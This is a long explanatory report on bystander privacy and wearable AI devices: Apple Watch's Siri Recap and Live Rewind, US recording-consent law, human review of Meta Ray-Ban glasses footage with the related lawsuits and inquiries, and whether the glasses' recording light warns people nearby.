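Live Rewind keeps the last 15 seconds of sound in a rolling buffer inside the Secure Exclave, the sealed compartment of the watch's chip, according to the Apple privacy paper quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work*. Apple says the watch turns that sound into text only when the wearer double-presses the dial.

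Siri Recap starts with a small AI model that detects whether anyone nearby is speaking, without transcribing the words. If someone is, the audio goes through the watch and the iPhone, and a condensed text goes to Apple's servers to be summarized. Fortuna (2026), in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, says the contextual information sent with the text can include what music is playing, calendar entries and a rough location such as "home" or "grocery store", but not GPS coordinates.

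| | Live Rewind | Siri Recap |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A double press for each transcript | A switch, or a schedule of times and places |
| What the wearer gets | The last 15 seconds, word for word | A title, a summary and key points |
| What reaches Apple's servers | Nothing, unless the wearer saves the text or asks Siri about it | Condensed text and context |
| How long the text lasts | About 30 seconds after the display dims, unless saved | Up to seven days with automatic deletion on, unless saved |
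| Signal to bystanders | A chime, an animation and a microphone icon | None |

Both features are off until the wearer turns them on. They need an iPhone 16 or later, excluding the 16e, and work only in English for now. Apple doesn't offer them in China or to users under 18. The age limit applies to the wearer, so a parent's summary can still include what a child says nearby.

Apple's delay in launching both features in the EU may be a response to privacy law, but it could also have little to do with recording bystanders. Both features require Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, which Apple is also holding back from iPhones and watches in the EU.

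Reports from early December 2026 disagree about whether Apple has released the features. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on 5 December that it had, but on 2 December Cox wrote that Apple was "about to launch" them. A CNN reporter who tested Siri Recap described it as still in beta, with no date for a wider launch (*I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks*, republished by IT Brief New Zealand, 2026). On 22 November, *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) also listed both features as still to come.

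The beta account is more convincing because Tangermann relied on other reporters' tests and cited no announcement from Apple. Apple may have added to the confusion by promising the features "in beta later this year with watchOS 27.3", which could mean test software or a finished update in which the two features are labelled beta. As of early December, the evidence suggests that the features are available only in test software.

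### The 404 Media test

Cox installed the test software and wore a Series 12 over Thanksgiving weekend, with Siri Recap set to listen all day. On the Monday he chatted with a barista, who didn't know about the watch. About ten minutes later a summary appeared on Cox's watch and phone, including how the barista had bought *Grand Theft Auto VI* for less than the usual price.

Cox then sat in a corner and typed while the barista talked to other customers. The watch summarized those conversations too, including holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. Cox hadn't consciously heard any of these details.

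At home, the watch captured his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call that the partner took in another room, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). The therapy summary included specifics of the session. The partner said "Oh Jesus" on seeing it, and also said that it didn't accurately reflect the conversation. An inaccurate summary can be worse for the person it describes than an accurate one, and, as with Bee, no audio remains to check it against.

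Apple says Siri Recap uses signals such as "speech duration and intelligibility" to favor conversations the wearer takes part in over those between people passing by. Cox concluded that it didn't do this, but Apple's claim is narrower than it sounds. Favoring one conversation over another only helps when two are going on at once, and Cox was silent. The customers weren't passing by, either, but stood at the counter and talked at length, clearly enough for the watch to follow.

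The duration and clarity of speech are also poor measures of participation. Apple says Siri Recap will summarize a lecturer if the wearer listens in a quiet room. Software that relies on such signals can have trouble distinguishing a lecturer from a talkative barista, since both speak clearly for a while as the wearer says nothing.

This was one person's test of unfinished software on its most intrusive setting, so it doesn't show how often the watch picks up strangers' speech. But the CNN reporter also captured private conversations by accident, because the feature stays on until the wearer or a schedule turns it off.

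### Avoiding a voiceprint at bystanders' expense

Siri Recap doesn't learn the wearer's voice. Tangermann reports that Victoria Song, who tested it for The Verge, found this made it much harder for Siri to detect when she was having a conversation. Her watch summarized TikTok videos from her phone as though they were part of her life. CNN's reporter had the same problem with a TV show and a video game, whose dialogue appeared in the Siri app like real conversations.

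With a voiceprint of the wearer, the watch could discard conversations in which the wearer didn't speak. If people within earshot talk for three hours a day and the wearer joins in for one of them, a perfect filter would remove two-thirds of the speech that the watch now processes for summaries. It would have discarded the customers' holiday plans, the therapy session and Song's TikToks.

Apple's choice not to store a voiceprint protects the wearer, since a thief or a court can't obtain one. The choice mainly disadvantages bystanders, whose conversations the watch can't reliably exclude, but it also makes wearers' summaries worse.

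Tangermann suggests that Apple may have had legal reasons for removing information about speakers. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint. A wearer could give that consent during setup, but the watch would also have to measure strangers' voices, as would the filter that Bee once planned. However, Apple's Face ID stores a face template on the phone, and an Illinois appeals court ruled in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) that Apple did not possess or collect face and fingerprint data stored that way. A voiceprint stored only on the watch might be treated similarly, although the court wasn't considering bystanders' voices.

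With a voiceprint filter, the summary would still include the barista's side of his chat with Cox, because Cox took part. A strict filter would drop lectures, unless the wearer could turn it off during them. The company would also have to be willing to discard what the filter identifies. Bee, for example, already recognizes its wearer's voice but still takes in the conversation around it.

Nobody has published a comparison of Siri Recap with and without voice recognition, so it isn't clear how much a voiceprint would improve it. Reviewers agree that the summaries are weak. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks that the privacy safeguards limited the feature's usefulness. Bloomberg's reviewer found little practical value in either Siri Recap or Live Rewind, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Watch’s Siri Recap and Live Rewind AI features* (2026).

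CNN's reporter had more mixed results. One summary preserved a detail for an upcoming story, and another gave a coworker who had missed a meeting a good idea of what happened. But one bullet point about Thanksgiving read only "Reassurance given that there will be enough food". Siri also got a health detail wrong in a conversation between the reporter and her husband, and identified her as the producer of a musical when a friend had been talking about someone else. The lack of speaker labels may have contributed to the last mistake.

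Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Before the text leaves the phone, Apple's software removes signs of tone and whatever it treats as non-essential, so a sarcastic remark could come across as sincere. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told CNN that much of a conversation's meaning lies in what the software removes.

### Signals to people nearby

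Live Rewind's chime plays even when the watch is on silent or connected to headphones. According to Bot Mutiny, Cox found it so quiet that people in conversation sometimes missed it, and he couldn't hear it himself in one café.

Siri Recap notifies the wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops, but it gives bystanders no signal. According to IT Brief New Zealand, there is no visual indicator because the watch isn't technically recording.

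That distinction also affected how CNN's reporter behaved. She usually asked people for consent before using Bee, but found Siri Recap harder to explain because it produces neither a recording nor a full transcript. She also found it much less intrusive than Bee or the Plaud NotePin S. Apple's safeguards may therefore make wearers less likely to ask permission, because less of what the watch does seems to require it.

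Apple promoted the features as an alternative to gadgets that record entire conversations, according to Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026). Critics doubted that bystanders would care about the difference. TechRadar's *Thanks to Siri Recaps, your Apple Watch is always listening* warned of a backlash like the one against Meta's glasses. Nick Heer, a blogger quoted in Tsai's *Audio Intelligence* (2026), expected people to react badly on learning that someone had passively recorded them, whatever Apple calls it. These predictions date from the week of the announcement, and few bystanders have had the chance to object because the features are still in beta.

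### One café under two recording laws

The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it illegal to intentionally intercept a conversation with a device unless at least one participant consents, who can be the person recording. The consent exception doesn't cover someone who records in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. For in-person conversations, the Act only protects speakers who reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting their words.

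Most states have similar one-party rules, but about a dozen, including California, require all-party consent.

Suppose a wearer chats with a barista, then sits in a corner while the barista talks to a customer. Siri Recap summarizes both conversations, and nobody else in the café knows.

New York requires only one participant's consent to record a conversation. The wearer's own consent is therefore enough to lawfully capture their chat with a barista, even if the barista doesn't know about it.

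When a watch transcribes a barista and a customer talking a few tables away, the wearer is in the room but not in the conversation. Neither speaker agreed to be recorded, so the one-party consent rule doesn't protect the wearer, even in New York. New York's eavesdropping law might still not apply, because it covers recording by a person "not present" at the conversation, and the wearer could argue that sitting nearby counts as being present, but the federal Act has no such wording.

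In California, section 632 of the Penal Code requires everyone's consent to record a "confidential" communication, so the wearer's consent alone is not enough for the first chat if that chat was confidential. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. A chat across a busy counter would rarely qualify. A barista who lowered his voice in an empty café to explain how he got a cheap game would have a better case.

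| | Chat the wearer joins | Chat the wearer only overhears |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Legal, because the wearer consents | No valid consent, so the wearer needs another defense |
| California | The barista must also consent if the chat is confidential | Both speakers must consent if the chat is confidential |

The two kinds of state would treat the overheard chat in mostly the same way, because both consider whether the speakers could expect privacy. The speakers probably couldn't expect it if a person in the wearer's seat could have heard them. It would make little difference that the wearer, like Cox, was typing and not paying attention. They would have a stronger case if the microphone had picked up words that a person in that seat couldn't make out.

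A therapy session at home is much more clearly private than a conversation at a café counter. In a state that requires only one party's consent, a partner's watch could legally capture the session if the patient agreed. In California, the therapist would also have to agree.

The wearer must also have acted intentionally. In *People v. Superior Court (Smith)* (1969), California's Supreme Court held that intent includes knowing with substantial certainty that the equipment will record a confidential conversation. Someone who turns on Siri Recap to take notes on their own meetings may not mean to capture strangers, but if they leave the watch on after reading several summaries of other people's private conversations, they will find it harder to claim the recording was accidental. With Live Rewind, the wearer presses the dial specifically to get the words someone has just spoken.

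### Whether a transcript without audio counts

Apple's claim that "no recording exists" is probably a weak defense under federal law. Congress defined interception as the "aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication, and contents as including its "substance, purport, or meaning". Neither definition requires anyone to save the audio. A wearer who reads a summary of a conversation has learned its substance, and a Live Rewind transcript contains the actual words.

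The buffer is a harder case because Live Rewind holds nearby speech even if the wearer never presses the dial, in which case it overwrites the speech without anyone having heard or read it. A court could find that nobody acquired the contents, or that the device acquired them the moment it captured the sound.

Apple's argument could matter more in California, where section 632 covers the use of an "amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop or record. A wearer could argue that a watch that keeps no audio isn't a recording device. The speaker could reply that buffered audio is a recording while it lasts, or that a word-for-word transcript is a recording in another form. That reply is weaker against Siri Recap's summaries, although the iPhone must transcribe the conversation to produce them.

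Federal and California law also exempt hearing aids and similar devices that people with impaired hearing use to hear normally. Someone who uses Live Rewind to catch words that others at the table heard might qualify. An all-day summary of strangers' conversations would be much harder to justify under this exemption.

By early December 2026, when Live Rewind and Siri Recap were both still in beta, no court had ruled on any of these questions for either feature or decided whether the wearer, Apple or both would be responsible. The wearer is the more obvious defendant, having chosen where and when the watch listens. In California, people can sue for $5,000 per violation, without proving any loss, if someone illegally records their confidential conversation.

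The blogger Dr. Drang, also quoted by Tsai, thought it unfair that a customer might have to defend a transcript made innocently and with Apple's encouragement. He suggested that Apple cover its customers' legal costs. Apple has no audio to hand over in a lawsuit, but a court could order the wearer to produce any summary saved on their phone.

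## Ray-Ban Meta glasses and the use of recorded footage

Apple says nobody at the company can read what its watches pick up, but Meta makes no such promise about its glasses. Meta's staff and contractors may look at images and listen to speech that wearers send to its AI assistant, so that they can improve it by checking and labeling real examples. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Kenya had watched footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. A class action followed within a week, and later an inquiry by two US senators.

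### Footage for the wearer and footage for the assistant

Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a short policy paper, describes two uses of the camera. In "active capture", the wearer takes a photo or video to keep. With "AI features", Meta AI uses the camera's view to answer a question, such as where in the room someone with impaired vision left their keys.

Photos and videos that wearers take to keep stay on the glasses until they move them to a phone. On a question-and-answer page, Meta (2026) answers the question of who can see them with "You, and only you — unless you choose to share them." Sharing includes asking Meta AI about a photo as well as posting it on Instagram. A wearer who asks Meta AI to identify a tree probably doesn't think of this as sharing a picture with the company.

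In a live AI session the wearer doesn't choose each image, so a session started for help with a recipe could capture anyone who walks through the kitchen.

| What the wearer does | Where the footage or sound goes | Whether reviewers may see or hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo or video to keep | The glasses, then the phone | No, unless the wearer shares it |
| Asks Meta AI about a view or a saved photo | Meta's servers | Sometimes, after filtering |
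| Runs a live AI session | Meta's servers, throughout the session | Presumably as for other uses of Meta AI |
| Speaks to Meta AI | Meta's servers, for up to a year | Yes, with the pitch of the voice changed |

The app's privacy settings are easy to misread. One switch controls "Additional Data", which includes data such as how often the wearer uses the glasses. According to a Meta help page, this switch doesn't apply to photos and videos. The digital rights group EFF recommends turning off both this switch and "Cloud media", the setting for temporary copies on Meta's servers. Even with both off, a wearer can't ask the AI about a picture without sending it to Meta.

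Keeping footage on the phone protects the wearer much more than it protects a bystander. In January 2026 the BBC reported that a man had used smart glasses to secretly film Dilara, a 21-year-old, on her lunch break. He posted the video on TikTok, where it reached 1.3 million views and exposed her phone number, according to *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Under Meta's rules, such a video stays private until the wearer chooses to share it, and Dilara had no say in that choice.

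### Changes to settings and policies in 2025 and 2026

Meta was already training on some images before 2025. PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice* reports that the company had told TechCrunch it might use images and videos shared with Meta AI in the United States and Canada to improve the assistant.

In April 2025 Meta emailed owners of the glasses about two changes to the defaults. Meta AI would always be able to use the camera unless the wearer turned off the "Hey Meta" voice command, and wearers could no longer stop Meta from storing their voice recordings (MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025)). A new supplemental privacy policy from Meta (2025) took effect on 29 April.

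On 27 May 2025 Meta began using EU residents' interactions with Meta AI to improve its AI. Sunglass Hut's sheet for shop staff gives the year as 2026, apparently by mistake.

In its bystander paper, published in July 2025, Meta said that the recording light on every Ray-Ban Meta model except the first would stay off for some of the assistant's uses of the camera. Meta promised to protect people in those images by other means, "like removing key identifiable information". The voice notice that took effect on 22 July set out the one-year storage period and the role of reviewers.

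The supplemental policy changed again on 21 October 2025, this time in a version that Meta published on its website. In 2026, the Singapore version took effect on 5 March, the Canadian version on 29 June and the UK version on 12 October. The terms that cover a particular clip therefore depend on the date and the wearer's country.

Some recordings may also have begun without a request. In October 2026, owners complained in online forums that a software update had made their glasses record conversations unprompted. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Meta said it had fixed the problem but did not explain the cause. One user has filed a proposed class action in California, alleging that his glasses recorded him several times when he hadn't said the wake phrase (*Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*, Law360).

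### What workers in Kenya described

The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published their joint investigation about Sama, an outsourcing company whose main operations are in Nairobi, on 27 February 2026. Meta had hired Sama for data annotation, which means labeling pictures, video and speech so that an AI model can learn from them. Typical tasks include drawing a box around each object in an image, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*.

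One worker told the newspapers that some videos showed people undressing or using the toilet, according to PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026). The worker doubted that the wearers knew, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." Other workers described credit card details and sex scenes. In one clip, a man put his glasses on a bedside table and left the room, and then his partner came in and changed her clothes.

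According to *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026), the reporters relied partly on interviews with Sama workers. Several workers gave similar accounts, and Meta accepts that contractors review some footage, so there is good reason to believe that intimate scenes reached the workers. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how often this happened, because annotators will remember intimate scenes better than mundane ones.

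It's also unclear how the bedside clip reached Kenya. If Meta's description of its system is correct, an ordinary video would have stayed on the man's glasses or phone. He may have left a live AI session running without understanding what the glasses were doing, or shared the video with Meta AI later without thinking about who might see it. It's also possible that Meta's public account is wrong and the system sends more than the company has described, which would be far more serious.

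Meta told the BBC that it filters footage before contractors see it, for example by blurring faces. Sources in the investigation said the blurring sometimes failed, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*. Sama said it knew of no work in which people reviewed sexual material or faces stayed "consistently unblurred", according to Barnes & Thornburg. Its statement about sexual material directly contradicts what the workers said, but its statement about faces is compatible with their accounts, because a filter can miss some faces without missing them consistently.

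Even perfect face blurring would leave bodies and bank cards visible, and someone who knows a person's home could recognize it. The annotators in Nairobi probably didn't know anyone in the clips, which limits the harm, but many people would still object to a stranger watching them undress.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the reports, according to *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026). This removed one group of reviewers but did not end human review. In September, a Meta spokesperson told Hong that the company may still review data from people who use Meta AI, and that this "works the same way as many other companies".

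### Bartone v. Meta

Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles sued Meta and Luxottica of America on 4 March 2026, five days after the investigation appeared. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and proposed to represent everyone in the United States who had bought the glasses.

Their case was originally about advertising. Meta's website had described the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" and "Built for your privacy and others' too". Bartone and Canu argued that these claims were false because using the assistant meant sending footage to Meta, where contractors might watch it. They alleged false advertising, fraud, breach of contract and violations of consumer protection law in both states. MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?* notes that, despite the intimate footage, the original complaint didn't rest on the right to privacy.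 The plaintiffs wanted damages and a court order requiring Meta to run corrective advertising.

Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 26 March, runs to 180 pages and names 19 plaintiffs. The purchasers among them argue that they paid extra for privacy they didn't get. The amended complaint also adds claims for users, alleging that Meta intercepted and passed on their private moments without consent.

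None of this proves that a contractor saw any particular plaintiff. Bartone alleges that Meta sent her footage to Sama, but only "on information and belief," a phrase lawyers use when they think something is true but can't yet show it. She would probably need Meta's records to prove it. Her claim as a buyer is easier, since she could have overpaid for the glasses because of a misleading promise even if nobody looked at her recordings.

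Meta's most obvious defense is that it disclosed the practice. Its terms for Meta AI state that the company will review interactions with the assistant and that this review "can be automated or manual", according to Fortune (2026). MediaLaws considers the disclosure too narrow because the supplemental policy's passage about "trained reviewers" and outside vendors concerns voice services and doesn't mention images or video. It also criticizes the policy for giving no storage period, though Meta's separate voice notice gives one for recordings and transcripts.

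Two rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California suggest how a judge might weigh the slogan against the terms. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the court held that shoppers needn't check the small print on a package to correct a misleading claim on the front. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), it held that the back of a package can clarify a front that is only ambiguous. "Designed for privacy" is vague enough that Meta could rely on *McGinity*. "Controlled by you" is more specific and harder to reconcile with contractors watching a clip that the wearer didn't know existed.

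A further amended complaint of 31 August 2026 added people who had never bought or worn the glasses. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data", because Meta never told bystanders about storage, training or overseas reviewers. Dozens of consumers have now joined the suit, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*, and Cole reports that more than 70 people are suing Meta over the exposure of intimate footage.

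Bystanders can't argue that they overpaid or relied on an advertisement, so they need a claim based on privacy itself. They also have even more trouble with evidence than Bartone, who knows when she wore her glasses. Someone who sat opposite a stranger on a train may never learn that they were recorded.

Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and "will fight them". The August complaint appears to be the latest major filing, and no ruling on the merits seems to have followed. Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* describes the suit as consolidated and the bystander class as only proposed.

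### Questions from the UK regulator and two US senators

The Swedish report also led the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, to raise the matter with Meta. MediaLaws calls this a formal inquiry. MediaPost's *Meta Sued For Using Smart Glasses To Collect X-Rated User Content* presents the American lawsuit as a result of the ICO's action, but the newspaper reports are a likelier cause, since the plaintiffs cite them directly and sued within days. Neither account includes a reply from Meta to the regulator. A member of the European Parliament also asked the European Commission about the same reports.

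A data protection regulator may help bystanders because it can examine how a company handles their data even if they never bought anything from it and don't know they were recorded. The ICO can also legally require a company to provide information, whereas journalists depend on what Meta chooses to tell them.

In the United States, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry on 29 October 2026 with a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Both had already signed a letter about face recognition in March (Senator Edward Markey's office, 2026). They now asked what testing Meta had done before selling the glasses, including whether it had considered their use for voyeurism. They also asked which images Meta used for AI training and whether people could have data about them deleted.

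The senators wrote that Meta had identified risks to bystanders before launching its first glasses in 2021 but had still sold a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". They also objected to keeping intimate images for AI development, since longer storage gives others more opportunity to see or leak them.

Deleting a bystander's images would be difficult even if Meta agreed to do it. To find every picture of that person, Meta would probably have to run face recognition on all of its stored images, which the same senators oppose for other reasons. Meta could avoid the problem by deleting images soon after the assistant has answered.

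The senators gave Meta until 25 November to reply, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026). Yildirim's report from the day of the letter contains no response from the company. Individual senators can't force a company to answer a letter, so the lawsuit may reveal more if it reaches the exchange of evidence.

### Whether disclosure would be enough

There is a serious case for labeling real footage. Wearers ask about crooked, badly lit pictures taken on the move, and a model trained only on tidy photographs is likely to handle these poorly. A wrong answer could hurt a blind wearer who asks whether a package contains nuts. A person checking past answers can spot mistakes the software missed. Similarly, Meta points out that recordings of people speaking a regional dialect help the assistant understand others who speak it.

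Meta can collect training data without requiring every wearer to contribute. Owners of Ray-Ban Stories, its first glasses, could turn off voice storage and still use voice controls. If they did, Meta deleted their recordings immediately after processing and kept them from reviewers. The assistant on current glasses does far more, but answering a question and keeping it for training are still separate steps. The plaintiffs' argument that the assistant requires human review is therefore too strong, and Meta's need for the data doesn't explain why US owners lost the option to turn off voice storage.

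If Meta made review optional, the people who volunteered might not be typical, and the assistant could get worse for everyone else. Meta could pay people to record the situations it lacks footage of. This would cost more than using what customers send anyway, but the people recording would know what the footage was for.

Many wearers don't know that people may review their footage. Barnes & Thornburg note that people often take "AI" to mean that only software handles their data. Sales staff may not correct this assumption. In its staff sheet, Sunglass Hut discloses that contractors sometimes review what users share with Meta AI, but it also tells staff to acknowledge concerns honestly while "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED". This moves the conversation toward photos kept on the phone, which contractors don't see.

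A clear notice before the first question to the assistant could fix most of this for the wearer. It might say that a person may look at the picture, and let the wearer refuse and still get an answer. That option matters as much as the wording, because a buyer who learns about human review after paying between $299 and $799, and can avoid it only by giving up the assistant, hasn't had much of a choice.

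Privacy notices do little to prevent accidental recording, though. The wearers the Kenyan workers described seem not to have known the camera was on, and accepting a warning weeks earlier wouldn't have made them aware of it. Ending every AI session when the glasses come off would have been more useful to the woman in the bedroom, if her clip reached Meta through a session left running.

Her case also shows why telling the wearer isn't enough. Even if her partner had read all of Meta's terms and agreed to them, she would not have known that anyone might watch her, and he could not have agreed on her behalf.

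The wearer has to read only one notice, but Meta could not realistically inform bystanders one by one. If a wearer in public asks the assistant about what they see ten times a day, and four bystanders are in view each time, bystanders would appear 14,600 times in a year.

Wyden and Markey accept human review when it serves a request "knowingly" made by the person in the picture. Bystanders almost never meet this condition, because the wearer makes the request. Meta can reply that people already appear in the background of strangers' phone photos, many of which end up on company servers. For a blurred figure in a busy street, an annotator seeing the image probably adds little harm. This argument is much weaker for someone at home, where they don't expect a camera.

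Protecting bystanders depends on what Meta does with the footage. The phone could blur people before sending the image, which would also keep their faces off Meta's servers, or Meta could exclude pictures containing people from training. Either step could make the assistant worse at answering questions about people, and blurring would still sometimes fail. But both would help bystanders who have never heard of the glasses, whereas a longer privacy policy would not.

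## Whether a recording light warns bystanders

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a small white light on the front of the frame that comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video. Meta says the light "makes it clear to others that the device is recording", as quoted by Good Law Project, a British campaign group. For that to be true, the light has to be on whenever the camera is in use. Bystanders have to see it, know what it means, and then be able to respond, such as by objecting or walking away.

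Many bystanders get no warning other than the recording light. The consumer website Security.org surveyed 103 owners of smart glasses for its *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*. Only 4% said they always tell people nearby when they record in public, and nearly a quarter said they never do. The 4% represents about four people, so the exact figure is unreliable.

### Whether the light is on

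The light is least reliable when the wearer uses the AI assistant. Hamburg's data protection commissioner examined two generations of the Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer. When the wearer asked the assistant to translate a menu or name a building, the light was fairly weak on the older model and stayed off on the newer one, according to Nicolaus (2026) in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, an article for the German newsroom CORRECTIV. Meta itself says that the light on later models doesn't come on for every use of the camera.

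Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, distinguishes between recording a scene and only processing it to perform a function. There is an argument for leaving the recording light off during processing. If the light came on every time the camera helped a blind wearer cross a street, it might be on for most of the day, and people would learn to ignore it.

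On the newer model, the light comes on for ordinary photos, which Meta normally doesn't receive, but it can stay off for pictures that the assistant sends to the company.

Some wearers also modify Meta's glasses to disable the light, 404 Media reported in 2025. Covering the light breaks Meta's rules, and the company says the camera stops working if someone tries, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Meta has also added tamper detection that can disable the camera if someone has physically altered the light, GMX reported. The Hamburg investigators found that people could still defeat the protection.

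Tampering with the light is probably rare among wearers, but the people who do it are the ones bystanders have most reason to worry about. Because tampering is possible, a bystander who sees no light can't be sure that the camera is off.

### Whether people notice it

The Hamburg investigators concluded that the light is hard to see in many settings, especially outdoors in sunshine. They thought only people very close to the glasses and looking at them almost head-on would regularly notice it. As Nicolaus points out, their report doesn't make clear which distances and viewing angles they tested, so their conclusion is more an expert judgment than a measurement.

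Germany's Federal Network Agency, which enforces a national ban on disguised recording devices, disagrees. It considers the light recognizable and therefore sees no grounds for a ban at present, according to *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026). The two findings may be compatible, since someone looking for a light can often see one that most passers-by would miss.

*Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos about smart glasses and headsets, found owners of the Meta glasses complaining that the recording light was too subtle in daylight. They had already bought the product, so they had little reason to exaggerate this flaw.

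The best experiment on whether people notice a recording light dates from 2015 and concerns webcams. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff and colleagues tested whether people noticed a computer's webcam light coming on. 45% noticed when working on the computer, but only 5% did when sitting in front of it doing a task on paper. A larger warning on the screen raised these figures to 93% and 59%.

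People might notice a recording light on glasses more or less often than one on a webcam. A friend talking with the wearer looks at their face, so they have a better chance of noticing the light than someone bent over a sheet of paper. A passer-by may not look at the wearer at all. Some of the café customers Denning and colleagues interviewed hadn't particularly noticed the glasses themselves.

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with today's glasses on people who don't expect it. CNIL reports that some data protection authorities doubt the lights work, because there has been no comprehensive field testing. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research on the devices, describes a study in which wearers kept a diary for two weeks and gave interviews about how they record. The survey notes that the study covers the wearers' experiences and their accounts of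 bystanders, but doesn't directly measure how often bystanders notice they're being recorded.

In *Seeing the Recording*, an online study by TU Wien in Vienna, participants watch short videos of social situations with different recording indicators. This is a good way to compare designs. But participants learn from the introduction that the study is about recording indicators, so they will be looking for them, unlike most strangers on a train.

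Researchers could easily test whether the light warns bystanders by repeating the café study with a working light on the glasses and asking customers whether they had noticed it. Meta could easily afford to fund this, and the results would be more informative than its assurance that the light makes recording clear.

### Whether people know what it means

HateAid, a Berlin nonprofit that supports victims of online abuse, found that 61% of adults did not correctly recognize the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports both figures without giving the survey's sample size, method or date. The method matters because people see the light much better in a close-up picture than on the street. HateAid has a stake in the result, since it has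 filed a criminal complaint against Meta and wants Germany to ban sales of the glasses.

In an American survey by Security.org, only 20% of adults were very confident that they could recognize smart glasses with cameras, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). This is consistent with HateAid's findings, but it can't confirm HateAid's percentages because it measures confidence rather than ability.

Suppose a wearer films 100 people with a working recording light, and 50% of them see the light. If 39% of those who see it recognize it as a recording signal, as HateAid's survey would suggest, about 20 of the 100 know that someone is filming them. The 50% figure is an assumption and is probably too high outdoors.

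The light's color is part of the problem. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* notes that people more commonly expect a red light to mean recording, while Meta's is white. Bee's earlier light turned red when the wearer muted the microphone, so someone who assumed that red meant recording would have thought the device was recording when it was muted.

People could learn what the light means as the glasses become more common, especially if makers agreed on one color. But *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), a sociological interview study commissioned by the EDPB, found that people differ greatly in how well they understand and can use smart glasses. Those who own a pair will probably learn what the light means sooner than those who have never tried one.

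### What a bystander can do about it

When someone raises a phone to film, the people in front of it can walk away, change how they behave or ask the person to stop. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, lists these options in CIVICUS Lens' *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (2026). The light on a pair of glasses gives people less time to react, because it comes on only when the camera does. If the wearer is taking a photo, they already have it by the time anyone can react.

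The bystander's remaining option is to ask the wearer to delete the recording. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that bystanders would have to physically approach the wearer to do this. That is easy enough with a colleague but can be frightening with a stranger who has just filmed you.

Some wearers also ignore objections. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) analyzed Instagram videos filmed with smart glasses and found that wearers often kept going after the other person showed discomfort or refused. In a subset of covertly filmed videos, they classified about 60% of the interactions as potential harassment, and many of the people filmed looked uneasy or tried to get away. Someone had chosen to post these videos, so they aren't typical of what wearers record. But they show that noticing the camera may not help bystanders much if the wearer doesn't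 care.

Ben Egliston, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that relying on a light leaves the burden on the people in the footage. He would rather place it on Meta, which makes the glasses and owns platforms where the videos end up.

The light still has some use. Phones don't usually have an outward-facing recording light, and someone determined to film in secret could buy a hidden camera instead. A friend who knows the glasses can check the light and ask the wearer to stop, and most wearers would presumably agree. But a wearer could also just ask a friend for permission. The light helps least with strangers, whose permission is hardest to ask for.

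### Alternatives to a small light

In a telephone survey of 1,164 people in Germany in May and June 2026, 82% said it was important for smart glasses to show clearly when they are recording, according to Bitkom's *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026). But 76% didn't want others to record them with such glasses at all, and a signal doesn't prevent recording.

The EDPB has suggested brighter lights, sounds, phone alerts and design changes (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*). Researchers and campaigners have proposed several other measures.

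| Measure | Main cost | Whom it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter or patterned light | Battery power and conspicuous glasses | Blind people and anyone looking elsewhere |
| Sound | Disturbance in quiet places | Deaf people and anyone somewhere noisy |
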